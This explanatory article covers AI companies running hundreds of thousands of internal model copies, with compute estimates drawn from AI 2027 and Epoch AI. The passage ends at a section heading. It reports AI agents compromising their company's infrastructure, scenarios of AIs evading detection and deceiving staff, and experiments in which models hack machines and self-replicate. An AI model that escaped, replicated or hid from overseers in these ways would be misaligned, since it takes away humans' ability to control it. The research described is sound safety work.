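# Large populations of AI copies working inside the company that built them

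## What it means to run a population of AI copies

A company that develops artificial intelligence can train one model, run hundreds of thousands of copies of it on its own computers, and set those copies to work on building the next model. The fullest description of such a company is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. In March 2027 of the scenario, an invented firm called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model named Agent-3. *AI 2027* equates this workforce with 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at thirty times normal speed. Human engineers stay on to manage the copies in teams. OpenBrain owns the chips, pays for the electricity and wants the work done, so the copies did not have to break into any computers to become so numerous. Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expect these developments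 later than they first did, but the arrangement does not depend on the year, and parts of it already exist.

### One set of weights, many copies

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and together the weights define the model. Software sets the weights during training by running enormous numbers of examples through the network and adjusting the weights after each mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, states that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Using the finished model is called inference. The chips use the weights to compute a reply to the input text,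 one fragment of a word at a time.

Training leaves the company with a file that contains the model. In the scenario *AI 2027*, this file is about three terabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive. The scenario puts a whole data centre's outgoing connection at roughly 100 gigabytes per second, which would transfer the file in thirty seconds. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, and each copy has the same skills.

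Human researchers are much harder to come by than copies of a model. To add a researcher as good as its best, a company must find someone who has spent two decades growing up and going to school, and several more years learning the trade. Transformer's article *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate by Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the field's biggest innovations. A company with a model that good could run thousands or millions of copies. The article compares the change to going from a single family doing all AI research to a city the size of New York doing it.

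Before a model can run, its weights must be loaded into the fast memory of the chips that do the arithmetic, usually several chips because a large model does not fit on one. This loaded model can serve many streams of work at once, so running another copy usually doesn't require another file. To compute the next fragment of text, the chips have to read weights from memory, and for a single stream that reading takes longer than the arithmetic. The serving software therefore groups dozens or hundreds of streams into a batch, reads the weights once, and computes the next fragment for every stream, repeating this many times a second. Each stream has its own context, the running record of its input and output. Nothing passes from one context to another unless a person or a piece of software arranges it.

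Here, a copy is one of these streams, with its own task and context. The population is all the copies running at one time, whatever their tasks. Starting a copy takes a new instruction and some spare memory. If each loaded model served 100 copies, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies would need 2,000 loaded models.

Copies of the same model start with the same abilities and faults because they share the same weights. They become different as their contexts fill with different information. A copy that has spent six hours on a broken data pipeline knows things that another copy on the same chips doesn't, and it loses that knowledge when its context ends unless it was saved elsewhere.

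### From answering questions to doing research

An agent is a copy that uses tools and works through a task over many steps, which makes it more useful to a laboratory than a copy that answers a question and stops. The software around the model, known as scaffolding, makes this possible. To repair a program, for example, the model writes a command to run the program's tests. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the error message to the context. The model then writes an edit to the code based on the error, and the scaffolding applies the edit and runs the tests again. The loop continues until the tests pass or someone stops it.

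A population can grow without a person starting each copy if agents have a tool for delegating work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "delegating tasks to other agents" in its definition of an agent, alongside creating files and taking actions on the web. An agent with permission to delegate can split its task and start more copies to work on the parts, so a researcher who launches four agents in the morning may have many more running by noon.

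An automated researcher is an agent that does the work of a human AI researcher. It proposes an idea, writes the code to test it, runs the experiment and interprets the result. These experiments consist largely of training and testing models, which takes chips. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas, as distinct from the power that runs the automated researchers themselves. *AI 2027* gives the two separate shares in OpenBrain's computing budget for 2027. Both draw on the same stock of hardware, so a company that runs more researchers has less experiment compute for each one.

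### The escape picture and the inside picture

Much writing on AI risk has imagined large numbers of AIs arising in another way. An AI first escapes, getting its weights out of the developer's computers and running on hardware the developer does not control. It then replicates autonomously, obtaining more hardware and running more copies of itself without human help. *AI 2027* also includes this possibility, as OpenBrain's safety team finds that an earlier model, Agent-2, might be able to hack into AI servers, install copies of itself, evade detection and use the servers as a base for whatever goals it had.

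Researchers treat the ability to replicate autonomously as a warning sign. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists it among the properties that matter most for loss of control, because it lets an agent spread beyond its developer's infrastructure, where it is harder to control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes experiments that test whether an agent can set up a complete working replica of itself, with weights, application code and the software environment they need, on other machines or clusters without human supervision.

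Under that criterion, the other machines may belong to the agent's developer. An agent that started unauthorised copies on its developer's cluster would be replicating without having escaped. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, which then run on foreign hardware. This is not an escape in the sense used here, because humans steal and run the weights for human purposes.

In the escape scenario, an AI starts as one copy or a handful and has to find its own chips and money before it can run many. Each copy it adds is another worker that the developer cannot switch off.

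A developer removes that difficulty by making the copies itself. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky predicted that humans would, by default, do most of the work of making AI systems numerous, because it is profitable. His argument rests on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. On his assumptions, the computing power that trained the first human-level model could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The exact figure depends on a forecast about a model that did not yet exist, but much weaker assumptions are enough to conclude that a company with the hardware to train such a model can also run a large population of copies and has strong reason to do so.

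Karnofsky kept part of the escape picture. Humans could still shut down the servers, so his essay has hostile AIs looking for property of their own, perhaps through human allies who rent it for them. It also mentions that the AIs might instead falsify what the company's staff can see and use the company's own server farm as their headquarters, in which case they would not need to move elsewhere.

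### Why companies make the copies, and what they plan

The obvious motive for running AI copies is that research labour is scarce. Transformer mentions reports that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure researchers from its rivals. Agents let a company buy more research without hiring. According to The Information, Mark Chen of OpenAI expects researchers soon to spend as much on Codex, the company's coding agent, as OpenAI spends on hiring them. The other motive is competition. The Information also reports that many researchers believe the first laboratory to reach recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and build their own successors, will be very hard to catch.

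In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He planned to run these systems on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors and acknowledged that the company might "totally fail" (*OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The 2028 system is meant to be a population rather than a single very capable program. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) gives the target as a fully automated system of many agents and quotes the company's description of it as "a whole research lab in a data center".

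OpenAI reached the first goal on schedule. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June 2026, the company's research staff worked more total hours than their agents. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human one, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), published in November, cites a newer OpenAI figure of 5.7. That would amount to about 1,900 agents running around the clock for every thousand researchers.

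These agents cannot yet do all the work of a laboratory on their own. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the company directs its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. It has passed up gains in mathematics that it believes it could make, because automated research seems more urgent. But Pachocki doubts that greatly accelerating the field is the right collective choice, and thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much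 longer.

Anthropic has announced no comparable deadline, though it is moving in the same direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its model, Claude. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, and agents there hand hours of work to other agents. Claude's weak point is still judging which goals to pursue. In one future the article considers, AI systems run an expanding "virtual lab" and people move to oversight and verification, though Anthropic does not regard this outcome as inevitable. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the article, has put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. Lermen cites this figure with a reminder that such statements come from commercial laboratories.

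All of this is internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internally deployed systems as a particular gap in what the public and policymakers know, and most of the available figures come from the companies.

### Size, output and control

The fact that a company runs a vast number of AI copies does not show that they accomplish a vast amount or that they are out of control. Each of those claims needs its own evidence.

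The size and speed of a population of AI copies depend mainly on hardware. Speed here means serial speed, which is how fast a single copy works, usually given as a multiple of human speed. Faster copies help with a task whose steps must be done in order, but additional copies hardly help at all.

The population's output is harder to estimate, because it does not rise in proportion to the number of copies. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and wait for the same results. Economists call the loss of output per researcher the parallelisation penalty and write it λ, where a value of 1 means no loss. In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies speed up its progress on algorithms only fourfold, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour.

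Control depends on permission, not on where the chips are. A set of agents is sanctioned if the company's staff started it and permit it. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, whether inside or outside the company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* attributes all of the first real incidents of limited loss of control, in 2026, to internal deployment. In one that summer, agents at OpenAI compromised the company's own research infrastructure. The handoff in the paper's title is a slower process in which companies delegate research to their agents in steps, each of which staff could approve, until no human direction, execution, review or authorisation remains.

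How much a population of AI copies speeds up research does not necessarily indicate how much damage it could do. A million copies might follow their instructions exactly but add little to research because they are waiting for compute to run experiments. A dozen agents with access to the training code could do serious damage without speeding up anything.

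## How many copies one company can run, and how fast

The hardware that trained a model can later run copies of it, so the compute used in training gives a first estimate of how many copies the company can run. The estimate depends only on the amount of training text, the speed of each copy and how long the copies run.

### Counting copies from the training budget

Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They measure text in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes; a hundred English words make about 130 tokens. To generate a token, the chips multiply each weight by a number and add the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight. Many recent models use only some of their weights, called active parameters, for any one token, so a model with P active parameters needs about 2P operations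 per token. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, applies this rule to OpenAI's GPT-5. It estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and so needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as generating text. The chips run the model forward over the training text, at 2P operations per token, and then work backward through the layers to find how each weight should change, which takes about 4P more. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6PD operations. Dividing 6PD by 2P leaves 3D, so the computation used to train a model is enough to generate about three times as many tokens as the model trained on. Model size cancels out because a larger model takes proportionally more computation both to train and to run.

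If each copy writes s tokens a second for T seconds, then:

number of copies = 3D ÷ (s × T)

Suppose a model was trained on 30 trillion tokens. The compute used to train it could generate 90 trillion tokens of output. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second produces about 315 million tokens in a year, so that compute could run about 285,000 copies for a year. At 50 tokens a second, it could run about 57,000.

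The one-year period is only a convention. If the training run took 100 days, the same chips could produce the 90 trillion tokens in another 100 days. At that rate, they could run about a million copies at once at 10 tokens a second each, or about 200,000 at 50 tokens a second.

Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought. Epoch AI puts human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is a little over eight a second. But speed in tokens overstates how fast a copy gets work done, sometimes by a wide margin, because a model may need more tokens than a person for the same job. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, while a person thinking for an hour uses 30,000. At 50 tokens a second, GPT-5 would have needed between half an hour and five and a half hours for such a task.

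### Corrections to the estimate

Chips run at a lower share of their peak rate in generation than in training, because in generation they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The formula assumes the two shares are equal. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak rate in the main stage of training. For generation, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI uses 5 to 30%. A company that trained at 30% and generated at 10% could run a third as many copies as the formula gives, or 95,000 instead of 285,000.

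Long contexts reduce the number further. The figure of 2P operations covers only the weights, but the model also has to process the stored record of earlier tokens for each new token. Agents build up especially long contexts, and how much computation these add depends on the model's design. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a September 2026 test of how long models take to begin answering a long input. The delay grew with the square of the input's length in two versions of GPT-5.6, and nearly in proportion to the length in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

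Accounting for reinforcement learning raises the estimate. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the weights in favour of the attempts that succeeded. These attempts use computing power that a calculation based on the original training text leaves out. Romeo Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, guesses that such later stages take 60% of a leading company's training compute in 2026. If so, the whole budget is two and a half times 6PD, and the 285,000 copies become about 710,000. Including the loss from idle chips brings the figure back down to about 240,000, so the two corrections nearly cancel, though only for these particular inputs.

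A company also has far more hardware than its final training run used. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI calculates that under 10% of it went to the final training runs for released models. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and the shares of computing operations would differ because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Even so, the computing budget for final training is closer to a minimum than a maximum for what a company could run if it set other work aside.

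### Karnofsky's several hundred million

Holden Karnofsky's much larger figure comes from the same kind of division. In an essay on Cold Takes, he took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of human-level AI by comparison with the brain and other biological quantities. Karnofsky assumed that training the first such system would take 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for one year.

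Karnofsky's population is larger because his model trains on far more tokens for its size. Each of his copies uses 10^14 operations a second, which at 10 tokens a second implies 5 trillion active parameters. Spending 10^30 operations to train a model of that size would take about 33 quadrillion tokens, roughly 1,100 times the 30 trillion in the example above. His population of 300 million is also roughly 1,100 times the example's 285,000.

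No known training run has used close to that much compute. The largest in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4's, for which Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations, a two-thousandth of what Karnofsky assumes. If each copy needed as much compute as he assumes, the compute used to train Grok 4 could run about 160,000 copies for a year, which is in the range of the simple formula.

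The computing power needed to run each copy is just as uncertain. Karnofsky used a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Epoch AI assumed that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, ten times his figure, and calculated that OpenAI's 2025 hardware could run only about 100,000 workers. Karnofsky described Cotra's report as a bounding exercise, not a prediction of a single system produced by a single enormous training run. His general argument still holds with 100,000 workers, but his comparison of the copies with 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population does not.

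### Trading number for speed

In the formula, a company can double the speed of its copies by running half as many, but on actual chips the speedup is smaller because of memory.

The chips' memory has to hold the weights and a cache for each copy. The cache stores intermediate results from the tokens already in the copy's context, so the chips don't have to compute them again. The copies in a batch share each reading of the weights, but the chips must read each copy's cache separately. How long all this reading takes depends on bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass from memory to the processors each second. Adding copies slows all of the copies down because the chips have more caches to read. Running fewer copies makes each one faster, but the chips still have to read all the weights, and each reading serves fewer copies.

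Dean works through two extreme settings on 1,000 specialised chips. According to the forecast, a leading company will design chips of this kind for itself by 2027. Each "chip" has sixty times the silicon of an Nvidia H100, the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024. It has 17.8 terabytes of fast memory, which it reads at 720 terabytes a second, 200 times the H100's rate. The model has 10 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, so its weights take up 5 terabytes.

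To run as many copies as possible, the company loads the model onto each chip separately. After 5 terabytes of weights and a reserve of 1.8 terabytes, each chip has 11 terabytes left for caches, enough for 440 copies at 25 gigabytes each. Each step reads all 16 terabytes of weights and caches, so at 720 terabytes a second, each copy generates 45 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips together run 440,000 copies at that speed.

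For the highest speed, ten chips share one loaded model and serve ten copies. The ten chips together read 7,200 terabytes a second, and each step requires reading 5.3 terabytes, nearly all of it weights. Each copy then writes about 1,350 tokens a second, but the 1,000 chips run only 1,000 copies.

The slow setting produces 19.8 million tokens a second in total, and the fast one produces 1.35 million, about a fifteenth as many. Each copy runs thirty times faster in the fast setting, but the company can run only one copy for every 440 in the slow setting. The fast setting can still be worthwhile for work whose steps must follow one another. A task of a million tokens takes about six hours at 45 tokens a second and about twelve minutes at 1,350.

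Most of the loss comes near the fast extreme. For early 2027, Dean projects 4,000 of these chips running 300,000 copies, each at 230 tokens a second, for a total of 69 million tokens a second. The slow setting would produce 79 million from the same chips, so running each copy five times as fast reduces total output by only about an eighth. Real hardware would probably do worse, since Dean's curves do not fully account for the time chips spend passing data to one another.

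Hardware built for extreme speed already exists, but it has the same tradeoff. Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip made from an entire silicon wafer, reads 21,000 terabytes a second but holds only 44 gigabytes. Holding Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model would take at least 114 of these chips, which would cost between $230 million and $340 million at the forecast's price of $2–3 million each.

The figure of 25 gigabytes per copy needs checking, because the 440,000 depends on it. In the standard design, a model stores two lists of numbers for every token at every layer, each as long as the model's internal width. Dean assumes 250 layers, a width of 50,000 and an average context of 20,000 tokens. At half a byte per number, the cache comes to:

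2 × 250 × 50,000 × 20,000 × 0.5 bytes = 250 gigabytes

That is ten times the amount in the calculation, and Dean does not explain the difference. Roughly tenfold compression is feasible. Designers commonly let several attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw on earlier tokens) share one set of stored numbers, which shrinks the cache severalfold. Without compression, each chip would hold 44 copies, and the 1,000 chips would run 44,000.

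Longer contexts also reduce the number of copies. Twenty thousand tokens is short for an agent. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* lists a limit of a million for both models. At an average of 200,000 tokens, the total would be limited to 44,000 copies even with compressed caches. Engineers can recover some of the lost capacity. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, says that agents' contexts overlap heavily, so the serving software can reuse stored results, and that it can also move caches from fast memory to slower storage. Moving caches helps most while an agent waits for a program to finish. Still, 440,000 copies is a favourable case, with short contexts and well-compressed caches.

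### The forecast for 2027

The scenario's population figures are based on this work. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, recalled that Dean did much of the compute forecast early and that the team used it more or less directly in the story. For 2027, Dean chose a compromise between running more copies and running them faster. The last column below gives the hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak processing rate.

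| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Model size (parameters) | Hardware running them (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 400,000 |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 600,000 |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 800,000 |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 1 million |

Dean expects the model to shrink during the year as the automated researchers find ways to get more ability out of fewer parameters. The forecast's summary gives a higher estimate than its quarterly figures, with about a million copies running at fifty times human thinking speed by the end of the year.

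All of this takes only 6% of the company's compute. Dean keeps the share low because more researchers would leave too little hardware for their experiments. The experiments' share rises from 14% to 35% over the year. In the first quarter, training runs take 30%, artificial training data 27% and customers 20%. Dean calls this division a best guess, and it is less reliable than the arithmetic about chips.

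Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a larger number in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from an earlier essay, in which the hardware used to train such a model could run "millions of instances of it", each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He links the number to the computing clusters that companies were projected to have by about 2027, and adds that slow software or the physical world might limit the copies.

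Amodei does not show a calculation, but Dean's forecast allows a rough one. In early 2027, the company in the forecast devotes five times as much hardware to training as to running automated researchers. If the training hardware could generate text as efficiently as the specialised chips, a generous assumption, it would produce about 345 million tokens a second. Taking 10 tokens a second as human speed, that is enough for about 3.5 million copies at ten times human speed, or 350,000 at a hundred times. Amodei's "millions" therefore fits ten times human speed but is too high for a hundred times. Later in the essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses as an illustration.

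### What developers had in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware, owned or rented, five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
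| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported of these. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used the mix of chips Nvidia was selling to estimate how many chips that represented. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, is nearly the same. Anthropic's figure is less well supported because it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

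Dean's hardware forecast has held up well. It predicted that the leading company would average a million H100-equivalents during 2025. OpenAI grew from about 390,000 to 1.74 million over the year, an average of roughly 900,000 if growth was steady. For 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by December, and projects that their computing power will grow about fourfold over the year. That would bring OpenAI to about 7 million H100-equivalents, matching Dean's figure for the first quarter of 2027.

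Spending has also grown quickly since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026).

Less is known about how the companies use their chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. These figures combine the compute used by research agents with the compute used by the experiments they run, so nobody outside the companies can check Dean's guess that research agents take 4% of compute in 2026.

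The total number of copies was probably in the millions by the autumn of 2025. Epoch AI estimated at the time that GPT-5 was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day on about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is 220 million tokens a second, enough for more than 3.5 million copies at 60 tokens a second. Most were answering customers. Epoch AI converted the same output into about 7 million "digital workers", using human thinking speed and the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for timed software tasks. The 90% range is 400,000 to 300 million, so the estimate is only a rough guide to scale.

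The same data can be used to check Dean's figure of 300,000 automated researchers. Six per cent of 7 million H100-equivalents is 420,000, slightly less than OpenAI was using to serve GPT-5. That much hardware could run about 3 million copies of a model that needs as little compute per token as GPT-5, at 60 tokens a second, or about 300,000 copies of one that needs ten times as much. The AI model in Dean's forecast would need more than thirty times as much compute per token as GPT-5, even by Epoch AI's highest estimate of GPT-5's size, and only the specialised chips make 300,000 copies of it possible. If the leading models of 2027 have fewer than 10 trillion active parameters, Dean's forecast of the number of copies is too low. Chips and software are also getting better at running agents. Epoch AI found that in the year to November 2026, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing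 capacity grew 2.6-fold.

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 66 tokens a second and Claude Fable 5.1 at 69, both at their highest effort settings. That is about eight times the speed of human thought, counted in tokens, but less than a third of the 230 tokens a second that Dean expects in early 2027. Some customers can pay for more speed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a fast mode for Claude Opus 5 that runs at about two and a half times its standard 53 tokens a second. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists a speed of 84 tokens a second, at $100 per million output tokens. Companies choose these speeds for the services they sell, and they could run their own AI researchers faster by putting fewer copies on each loaded model.

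The forecast exceeds current figures most in the number of copies doing research. At OpenAI's latest ratio of about 1,900 round-the-clock agents per thousand researchers, a laboratory with 5,000 researchers would have fewer than 10,000 agents at work, compared with Dean's figure of 300,000 for early 2027. Even 5,000 researchers is a generous assumption, since Epoch AI put the combined staff of all the frontier laboratories at around 10,000 people in 2025, and not all of them were researchers. The chips for a much larger research population exist, but the company would have to take them from customers, training runs or experiments. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

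## What the company supplies that an escaped AI would have to find

A company that wants more automated researchers can take chips from its other projects to run them. An escaped AI would have its weights and the machine they were running on, and would have to find everything else itself.

METR, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, called this situation rogue replication in November 2024. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR's analysis treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) split the problem into four abilities that it could test separately. According to AISI's *RepliBench*, an AI would have to obtain its own weights, get money or computing power, set itself up on new machines, and keep its access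 to them while evading human control. When the company's staff start a copy, it needs none of these abilities because people have already done the work.

| What a population needs | Inside the company | After an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The company assigns them | The AI must rent, buy or break into machines |
| Electricity | Comes with the data centre | Comes with the machines, until their owner cuts it |
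| Money | Revenue and investors | Work, fraud, theft or human allies |
| Storing and moving the weights | The file is already beside the chips | The AI must copy a very large file to each new site |
| Fast links between chips | Built into the data centre | Present in a rented cluster, absent between scattered machines |
| Repairs | Technicians replace failed parts | The machine's owner does the repairs, and may find or erase the copy |
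| Secrecy | No need to hide from the company | The AI must hide from hardware owners, its developer and the police |
| Protection from shutdown | The company wants the copies running but can stop them | Many people want to stop the copies, but no single switch does it |
| Experiment compute | A share of the company's chips | More chips, on top of those that run the copies |
| Training data | Existing collections, and chips to generate more | Public data, and anything the AI took with it |
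| Access to the training process | Agents write code for the company's next model | The AI can retrain its own weights but cannot reach the next model |

### What the hardware would cost

In Dean's forecast for early 2027, the company's 300,000 automated researchers run on 4,000 specialised chips that cost $600,000 each:

4,000 × $600,000 = $2.4 billion

The computing for these copies has a total cost of ownership of $2.4 billion, or $8,000 per copy, which normally covers running the chips as well as buying them. The company in the forecast spends $20 billion on computing in a single quarter. An escaped population of the same size would have to earn, steal or borrow the $2.4 billion.

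An escaped AI would probably need much more money, because the company designs these chips for itself and doesn't sell them. Dean expects Nvidia's R200 Ultra, a processor for the general market, to cost $100,000 in 2027. Matching the memory bandwidth of the 4,000 chips would take 150,000 of these processors, which would cost $15 billion. Renting the same bandwidth would cost $48 million to $77 million a day. That estimate assumes 800,000 H100s, at the price Air and colleagues give of $5 to $8 an hour for two.

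A purchase on this scale would also be hard to hide. The 4,000 chips have the processing power of 400,000 H100s, or 1% of all the AI hardware Dean expects to exist worldwide at the end of 2026. They would draw about 220 megawatts at his 2027 average of 550 watts per H100-equivalent.

But an escaped population could start small. A model that fits on one A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2021, costs $1 to $2 an hour to run, so a thousand loaded models would cost $9 million to $18 million a year. An AI good enough to do skilled remote work could plausibly earn more than it costs to run and spend the surplus on more copies. The $2.4 billion therefore measures how far behind the company an escaped population would start, but doesn't rule out its survival. As the population grew, each new account and payment would give investigators something to trace.

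In the 2025 tests, models already had some of the skills needed to earn money and rent computing power. They could navigate cloud providers' websites and handle cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity checks that banks require, though AISI expected better image generators to help.

### The experiments in self-replication

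Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether an AI could copy itself onto a device it could already reach. They tested each of 32 systems ten times, and 11 succeeded at least once. The success rate was 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters and 70% for one with 123 billion. Anyone can download the weights of all the models tested, so none had to steal its own weights.

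Air and colleagues, who work with the American group Palisade Research, also required the agent to break into the target machine. Each target had one planted security flaw and no other defences. A run succeeded if the agent got in, installed a model there and received a reply from it. The Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen instead because their own files are not publicly available (Min 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*).

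| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

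Claude rose from 6% to 81% in nine months because it got better at copying and installing the model. Claude Opus 4 had already broken into the target in all 36 of its runs. The rise doesn't show whether Claude could get its own weights out of Anthropic's computers, which an escape would require.

In a separate run, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, as each new copy attacked the next machine. Long chains were less reliable in the main tests. The larger Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At those rates, about one attempt in a thousand would succeed on all three targets without a retry, although an agent outside a laboratory could keep trying.

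The researchers told the models to replicate. Air and colleagues cite AISI as reporting no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as the models became more capable. On 11 of AISI's tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models did better at getting money and computing power than at setting themselves up on new machines and staying there. AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

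Outside experts doubt that replication could reach a large scale soon. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called the Palisade agent "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to replicate feasibly at present. The larger Qwen model's weights fill about 119 gigabytes, and experts told Live Science that moving files of this size through a monitored network would probably look suspicious. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly said that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this with a language model outside a test.

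Air and colleagues reply that AI companies move large models around all the time, so the traffic may not stand out. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the typical organisation takes ten days to detect an intrusion. Their reply is good for the networks of AI companies but weaker for ordinary offices, which seldom have suitable chips anyway. The researchers think the main obstacle would be finding servers that have the right chips and are also reachable and vulnerable, a step they did not test.

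Cheap household devices are much easier to find. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied replication on hardware such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. One model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine device types. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes over the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, completed the sequence in simplified tests. According to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, those tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

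They expect such a population to double in days. If it doubled every three days and nothing stopped it, one copy would become 300,000 in about eight weeks. That would equal the number of automated researchers in Dean's forecast, but each copy would be a small model on a slow processor, far less able to do research.

### Running a large model without a data centre

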